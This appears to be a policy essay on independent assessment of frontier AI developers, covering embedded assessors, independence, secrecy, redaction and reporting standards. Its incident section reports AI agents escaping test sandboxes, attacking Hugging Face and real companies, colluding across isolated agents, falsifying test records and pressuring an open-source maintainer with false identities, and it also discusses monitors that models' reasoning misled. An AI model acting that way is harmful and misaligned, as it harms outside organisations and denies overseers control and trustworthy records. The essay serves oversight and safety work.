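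Access to versions of a model from earlier in training can help outside assessors, because a model may show suspicious behaviour halfway through training and then stop. Either the training removed the tendency or the model learned to hide it, and the finished model looks the same in both cases. An assessor with the earlier versions can at least see that the behaviour occurred and needs explaining. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of OpenAI's o3 that shows how much can change during training. In one stage, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%.

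That figure shows that a model's behaviour towards tests can change during training, but not that o3 was scheming. A final test could also have detected the increase, as long as the model's output still mentioned that it might be in a test. The case for assessing models during training is that a later model's output may no longer mention this, so a final test could miss the change. METR had the same worry about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol.

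Apollo is recommending assessments that it plans to provide itself. But the first steps would require fairly little from developers. A developer can offer saved versions through the same kind of interface as a finished model, and outsiders can test them while training continues, without delaying the release. Access to the training tasks and rewards is a much bigger request, because these are among a company's most valuable secrets.

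Another reason not to rely on the release date to decide when to test is that risk also changes after release. AISI, the UK institute, lists several times to test, including when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, when a developer connects a released model to new tools, and when someone else publishes a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

### Working inside the company

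Some questions are about the company more than any one model, such as whether it would notice if an AI agent used by its own staff did something harmful. To answer them, assessors need to see the systems in operation. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describe two short embedded assessments that came before the standing arrangements of autumn 2026.

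In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. There was only a tentative plan for a second engagement. METR found several weaknesses that nobody had known about and reported its findings to Anthropic, which repaired at least one weakness within a day. METR later included an account of the work in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it could publish without the companies' approval. METR's public account doesn't mention a procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to repair.

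In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but needed six, because they had follow-up questions and the first set of records had gaps. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI received the findings before publication and could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms.

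Both assessments fall between the assurance levels. METR's employee at Anthropic could test a live system, which goes beyond the limited level, but spent three weeks on part of one system, far less than the moderate level requires. The investigators at OpenAI found that being inside a company did not guarantee full access.

Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from reaching, and whether its models behave as intended during training and use. The March assessment partly covered monitoring. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial assessment of the restrictions on what agents can reach, and they expect developers to be reluctant to allow one because details of how security controls are configured would be very useful to an intruder.

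They also recommend that assessors stay permanently. A company's internal systems change so often that the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date, and assessors who have left cannot check whether a repair still works. Other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners are continuously present at the largest American banks. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but inspectors without a vetted laptop and system permissions could do little on arrival. A permanent team would already have both.

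Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside assessors ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's pilot with four organisations could spread the work and make the company less dependent on one assessor's judgement.

### Independence from the company being assessed

An assessor with excellent access may still soften a finding if the developer can punish them for it. Much of the debate about assessors' terms is about removing the developer's ability to punish them.

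Developers currently choose their assessors, so they could pick ones they expect to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and at their highest level they want several independently selected teams. The GovAI paper hardly discusses who should choose the assessor, and none of its seven design questions is about this. The omission is important because every other protection is weaker if the company can choose a different assessor next time.

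The sources agree more about how assessors should be paid. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, wants assessors to avoid significant commercial ties to a developer and any payment that depends on the result, and Charnock and colleagues adopt the same conditions. Brundage and colleagues go further and require someone other than the audited company to pay, from their high assurance level upwards. They do not claim to know who that should be, and the Frontier Model Forum also lists sustainable funding as an unsolved problem.

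METR worked unpaid when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, which removed the fee as a source of pressure. But an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to return, and losing access could matter more than losing a fee to an organisation whose reputation depends on access to the newest models. An agreement that guarantees access for a long period, and prevents the developer from ending it because of a bad report, would address this pressure more directly than any rule about payment.

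Individual assessors can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Such a rule covers a researcher's shares, but not their hope of a job there. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period for AI assessors, along with rotation so that they do not become too close to the staff they assess. Both measures are difficult in such a small field, because people may not take a job that rules out their most likely next employers, and each new assessor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. An easier substitute is for colleagues who do not work at the company to review the findings.

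The AI Evaluator Forum and the GovAI paper both call for the assessor to decide what the report says. Under both proposals, the developer could correct errors and remove sensitive details, but not findings it merely dislikes. Amodei has proposed similar limits, but his would let Anthropic redact commercially sensitive material. That category is broad enough to have covered most of METR's best evidence in its October study. The GovAI paper also suggests that reports summarise the terms of the engagement, which could conflict with the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's sample terms.

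Charnock and colleagues propose a way to escalate findings when a company does not respond. Assessors would send findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and take serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. If both failed, assessors could go to a government body, but Charnock and colleagues leave this step out of the minimum they propose because developers might refuse to take part. They also want agreements to preserve assessors' whistleblower rights.

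These steps are sensible, but the paper does not specify which findings should trigger them. Without agreed triggers, an assessor who goes to the board over the safety lead's objections is making a personal judgement about a company that controls their access. An agreement could at least name a few automatic triggers, such as a serious weakness left unfixed after a set number of days.

### Cost

Developers would have to vet the assessors, give them equipment and make staff available to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies already do most of this for every new employee, and that a standard contract and a single liaison would reduce the remaining work. They also note that, by OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and "incurred great cost". Hosting a few assessors would cost much less than such an incident, but it would save money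 only if they prevented incidents, and there is no evidence yet of how often they would.

The burden on assessors is harder to dismiss. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into one developer's offices are not available for pre-release tests elsewhere. Analysis can also be expensive. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted work on the OpenAI records used about $400,000 in API credits, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire limited-level audit. Their estimates may therefore be too low for assessments with large volumes of agent records. An assessor that refuses the developer's money will need other funding for such work.

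### Secrecy on both sides

Assessors inside a company will see and overhear things that have nothing to do with their task. Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed laptops, logged activity, limits on what assessors can take away, and separation from unrelated teams. They add that an assessor whose contract requires a waiting period before joining a competitor could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to join one immediately.

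That is true of one person leaving one company, but an ordinary employee does not usually work for two competitors at once. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside within a few months, so its staff could unintentionally carry general know-how from one to the other, even without copying any files. Sending different people to each company would reduce this risk, but that again requires more qualified assessors than the field has.

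Outside assessments could also expose developers to legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer could face a similar order for an assessor's findings. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. The GovAI paper suggests that assessors notify the developer of any such demand and seek protective orders, but accepts that developers will largely have to bear the risk. That is probably right, because an assessment that could never produce embarrassing evidence would have little value.

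Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that assessors also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. This is hard in embedded assessments, because the laptops and activity logs that protect the developer's information also let the developer see the assessor's tests. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence what the auditor does, which is difficult to combine with close supervision on the company's machines.

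Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually let assessors test a model without either side seeing what the other has put in. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small models not in commercial use. Until it works on full-sized models, assessors could run their most valuable tests only on their own equipment and use the company's machines for work that requires inside access.

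## Keeping the tests themselves from causing harm

An assessor who runs a test on their own equipment is also responsible for containing it. In 2026, OpenAI, the testing contractor Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute all ran cyber tests in which AI agents went beyond the exercise's targets and acted against real organisations or people.

### Why a test can be dangerous

Testers usually switch off the developer's filters when they measure a model's cyber ability. They give it tools for breaking into computers, and sometimes internet access, since a human attacker would have both. The tasks reward persistence, because an agent that stops at the first obstacle scores badly. Anthropic considers cyber evaluations unusually likely to push models towards working around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour turns up.

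Nobody knows how capable a new model is before testing it, so a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that contained the previous model may fail to contain the new one.

Broken tasks increase the danger, because an agent that cannot succeed in the intended way often keeps looking for another. In an ordinary test, this leads to reward hacking and a misleading score, but an agent with internet access may misuse someone else's computers to complete the task.

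### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness. The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

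OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but they kept compromising parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July. Agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

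Anthropic's incidents took place in a test environment built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models then did. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran within about an hour, and used what it gained to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. A fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was discovered later.

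Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, in which an OpenAI model had attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. A contractor's mistakes can affect several of the developers that use it. According to Willison (2026), Google has since confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident involving the same contractor.

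The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

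Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are weak evidence of how either model behaves elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs.

| Test | When it happened | Who noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
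| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | 7 to 13 July | Security staff at Hugging Face and at OpenAI, separately | 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Claude at Irregular, three cases | From April | Anthropic, searching old records on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude at Irregular, fourth case | January | Anthropic, after assembling records for METR in August | After 31 August |
| AISI's simulated networks | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security staff, on 28 July | 4 August |

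Anthropic and AISI each published within about a week of noticing their incidents. Anthropic's longest delays came before anyone noticed. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic's earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January case, which it found later, had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

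Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the set of records that contained the fourth case. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The early accounts were also less reliable about why the agents had acted than about what they had done. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also reran the research model, whose decision to stop had been one of the reassuring parts of the first account, and it continued the attack most of the time.

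### How far outsiders could check the Hugging Face incident

The METR and Redwood Research investigation at OpenAI was close to an audit. The investigators used non-public records to answer seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the models had and whether they concealed their actions. But the investigators had no standard to judge OpenAI against, and confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was out of scope.

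During the first two of their three two-day visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. They also had a copy of the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

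To check how complete the records were, the auditors took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts included only a little over 90% of it because many had small gaps. Other auditors could use the same method whenever a company chooses which records they see.

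The investigators could not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. The agreed scope also excluded that question. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

Agents had controlled some of the evidence. They had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only falsifications that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have edited the board.

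The AI agents that did much of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

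The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The investigation's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the repairs will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data, neither of which METR could do at OpenAI.

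A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that the US transport accident investigator has. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worrying about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their choices about what to write and redact.

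### What the organisations changed

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running work that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, and moved some to more secure environments, as Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reported. It also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments, attack them itself, and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" cyber threshold.

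Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and kept its riskier training environments shut for several weeks. It moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

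Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules. Tests have no internet access by default. Testers must verify the sandbox before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. These precautions are sensible, but they also give a developer some control over how outsiders test its models. For example, Anthropic will help decide when a test of an unreleased model may use the internet.

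AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is extending the network controls it already used in all its other evaluations to its simulated networks, and adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and planning an outside review by METR. Irregular paused the evaluations affected by the OpenAI case and promised a white paper on containment. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope, isolation and stop conditions of outside tests.

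OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all paused work, tightened isolation and expanded monitoring. Anthropic and AISI also concluded that testers must check whether a task is solvable and allow internet access only as an exception. This agreement is encouraging because the failures differed. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, Irregular had left one open by mistake, and AISI had chosen not to have one. But the organisations had read one another's disclosures, so they did not reach these conclusions fully independently.

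It is too early to say how well the changes work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

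### Security at the assessors

Attackers can also target the assessors, who have access to unreleased models and confidential results. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes strict login rules, approved devices and limits on which transcripts each researcher can see. In March, attackers stole one of METR's access keys from a researcher's personal server, which those controls didn't cover. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models.

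According to METR (2026), nobody noticed sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert them and no spending limit on the key. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. METR took the service down, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent researcher later reported it. METR believes the attackers did not obtain any sensitive data.

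METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where possible. It published its account on 31 August, after showing it to several AI companies and making minor wording changes. An initial scan of METR's own evaluations had found no agents hacking outsiders.

### What to verify before a test starts

Before a test of a capable agent starts, someone with the authority to postpone it should confirm that:

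- The environment can reach only the networks in the test plan. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that theirs was connected to the internet.
- The sandbox can hold this particular model. OpenAI's did not hold the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model itself look for weaknesses beforehand, without internet access and under close supervision.
- Agents running at the same time cannot communicate, and earlier ones cannot leave anything for later ones, as happened at OpenAI and AISI.
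- The task has a solution within the rules. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had such tasks.
- The prompt states the limits as instructions. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and AISI's did not say what agents could do online. Instructions are not enough by themselves, since OpenAI's agents joined the attack knowing that it was outside their task.
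- No fictional target shares a name with a real organisation. This coincidence led both Claude Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model to attack real websites.
- A monitor can stop the test while it is running, and does not rely on the model's own explanation. AISI noticed the behaviour three days after it began. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated.
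- The agents cannot alter the records of the test, as some did at OpenAI.
- A named person will act on warnings and knows whom to notify. OpenAI missed early signs of trouble, and by 30 July Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations it then knew its models had broken into.
- The tester's access keys have spending limits and alerts, and its public systems hold no sensitive results. METR's two incidents exposed gaps in both.

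## Publishing findings without sensitive detail

An assessor who finds that a safeguard fails, or that a model can help with a dangerous task, has to decide how much to publish. Other testers could learn from a full account, but so could attackers and competitors. Assessors therefore usually publish the conclusion and leave out details that would expose a trade secret, weaken a system's security or help someone cause harm. Companies tend to call all such details "confidential", although the three kinds need to be kept from different readers and for different lengths of time.

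### Three reasons for withholding a detail

Some details would help an attacker whatever the developer does. For example, retraining a model does not make it safe to publish a test record that shows how to carry out a difficult step in making a pathogen. Such details should go only to people who need them to judge the risk, such as a government institute and a few vetted specialists, and it may never be safe to publish them. Publicity can also do harm by pointing malicious people towards a possibility they had overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) calls these two dangers information hazards and attention hazards. It sorts findings from biological tests into three tiers: those for the public, those for trusted experts and those kept inside the company. As a precaution, a detail that members are unsure about stays with the smaller audience.

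A weakness in a filter or monitor is dangerous only until someone repairs it. The developer needs to know first, then any other developer whose product may share the weakness. Once it is repaired, publishing it does little harm and may teach other testers something. OpenAI could safely describe the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent because it had already fixed them. Publication should therefore wait for the repair, and may have to wait longer if other companies are still exposed.

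Companies withhold trade secrets to keep them from competitors. A government institute can see the material immediately if it keeps it confidential, and most members of the public couldn't use a training method. Trade secrets also lose value as other companies work out the same thing, so a contract can set in advance the date when confidentiality ends.

Competitors are the people a company least wants to tell about its training methods, but they should be among the first to hear about a flaw they may share. A company that treats both as confidential won't tell them about either. Some details raise both commercial and safety concerns. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October study because it could accelerate other developers, which is also a safety concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

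### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR faced all three problems in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which used non-public information from four competing companies. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March. They also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff combined this information with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, a METR employee's findings from testing Anthropic's monitoring, and incidents that companies had reported to METR privately.

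METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from the approved facts and public sources. The companies received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to veto the report. A month later, however, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

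METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its broad access allowed it to state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

According to a redaction statement near the top of the report, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. This statement is useful because METR saw the material before and after the removals. But it covers only METR's conclusions about risk, and METR decided what counted as important. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not mark. A reader with a different question, such as which kinds of monitoring work best, cannot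 tell whether those details would have helped.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. Until a company had approved any of its non-public information for publication, it could leave the project unannounced. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is. Being able to leave also gave each company some leverage over redactions, because METR would have lost the information of any company that left.

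METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. These omissions were probably not a serious problem, since a careful writer would drop such claims anyway. METR does not discuss whether it was equally strict about flattering claims, which matters more.

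The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe would be a simple way to deal with the silent exit. It would let a developer block the findings, but the public would still learn that the assessment took place, when, and for what purpose. Readers would then have some warning that the published results might be a favourable selection.

### Why leaving out names protects little

Companies could also ask METR to anonymise their information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. However, the report names all four participants, so anonymity does not hide much.

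Suppose an assessor writes that one of four named companies has a serious gap in its monitoring. A reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-four chance of guessing which, or one in two if published documents rule out two of them. An unaffected company can rule itself out, so it starts at one in three. The three unaffected companies also have a good reason to deny that the finding is about them, because the anonymous version casts suspicion on all four. Once all three have denied it, they have identified the fourth, even though each spoke only about itself.

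Totals can reveal just as much. If three of the four companies are reported to use a certain safeguard, the one that does not use it can work out that all its rivals do.

Anonymity also does little to address the reasons for withholding the detail. An attacker who knows of a weakness at one of four companies can try all of them, and will reach the right one after 2.5 attempts on average. A competitor can copy a training method without knowing who invented it. Removing the name mostly protects the company's reputation, and only until someone works out which company it is.

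METR's approval of individual facts worked better because it dealt directly with the sensitive details. METR also published conclusions about internal agents in general without singling out any company, but this means the public cannot tell which company most needs to improve.

### How a denial or a comparison can reveal a fact

The same kind of inference can expose a secret in conversation. METR has rules for this because its staff know which developers have given it unreleased models, information that outsiders would like to have.

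METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to a level open only to particular project members. Documents and chat channels are labelled with their level, so staff do not have to remember it. The strictest level covers facts about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and which company made them. Only the researchers evaluating a model may see its output, and they use a separate, secret copy of METR's analysis code. Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows the model's real name, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab".

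METR warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to a model. If they said "no" about every company they were not working with and declined to comment on the others, a journalist could ask about each company and read every refusal as a yes. Staff therefore have to give the same answer whether or not they have access.

Comparisons carry a similar risk. A METR researcher who says that no company has a model that can do some task may reveal the limits of unreleased models METR has tested. METR lets staff compare models using its published results, but asks them to avoid sweeping statements about what companies can or cannot do, except in official communications.

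METR also lists more mundane sources of leaks, including meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms, poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets by people with inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Any assessor that works with several developers could easily adopt these rules, though they make evaluations less accurate because fewer colleagues can see the work and notice mistakes.

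### Who approves publication

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors may publish their research for non-commercial purposes if they disclose no confidential information without written permission and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing approval.

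Under these terms, an assessor's own results are confidential if they come from a model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. Waiting for the launch therefore helps only with results from the released version, not with results from versions that OpenAI keeps to itself, such as helpful-only models. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. After two years, the model will usually have had several successors, so the result will be of little use for judging current risks.

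In June 2025, METR published a preliminary note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, about the information outsiders need to see the risks. An AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, reports that METR suggested tiered disclosure, with some information going to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. According to the summary, METR also saw a risk that disclosure would leak competitive information and give developers an incentive not to look for risks. The second problem is more serious, because a company that has to disclose whatever it finds can protect itself by testing less. Disclosure rules would therefore work better alongside rules about which tests a company must run.

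OpenAI's terms and the proposal by Charnock and colleagues differ most in practice when the developer doesn't respond. Under OpenAI's terms, an assessor cannot publish until OpenAI agrees, so a slow review has the same effect as a refusal. Charnock and colleagues suggest a time limit for the developer's review instead.

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement can mislead, because readers may take a company's participation as a sign that its practices are sound. A summary can omit a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it exposed an important weakness. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, in which the assessors state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also want developers to publish which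 recommendations they will adopt and explain why they rejected any important ones.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Companies have to be especially careful when they publish chemical and biological tests, but can still report a good deal about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, the design and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum.

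One criterion requires the developer to explain which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In an invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would only lead to more testing. The developer can publish this threshold and how it would interpret the results without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

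STREAM says developers should print at least one example question but may black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that keeps the structure of the task and hides the pathogen and the procedure. It also gives the approximate length of the removed passages and ranks the question's difficulty at the 54th percentile. A reader can see that the test demands a long, technical plan without learning what the plan contains.

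The other solution is attestation. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about it.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A badly designed test can score full marks if the developer describes it completely, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

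Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they invited the companies to object to their assessments before finalising them. At least one company had met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least partly, and eight of them fully. No company did nearly as well on any single test:

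| Model | Criteria at least partly met, for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Some of the most misleading omissions had nothing to do with secrecy. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, no better than its predecessor o1, in a format where each question had only one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models the harder format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

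None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no specific results that would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that concerns about security, contamination or commercial value may explain the first two omissions, and recommend redacted examples and attestation to address them. The third omission is harder to excuse, because an attacker gains little from knowing which results would have changed a company's conclusions. Some companies prefer to weigh all their evidence together, as OpenAI told METR during the gpt-oss review, and it is difficult to register that kind of judgement in advance. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list of results that the company could revise.

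The study describes three reports from 2025, in which reporting seemed to be getting more detailed. But companies could have filled many of the gaps in their reports by copying one another's better practices.

### Tests in which model and questions both stay secret

Redaction hides secrets that one side has already seen, while a secure enclave is meant to stop either side from seeing the other's secrets.

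An enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that the chip creates at the start and destroys at the end. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before sending in the model and the questions. Each must also approve the other's code before it runs. When the test is over, the enclave releases the result to one or both parties, as they have chosen.

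*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the early trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing sensitive material. It took less than two hours to run. Anthropic could read UK AISI's testing code but not the questions.

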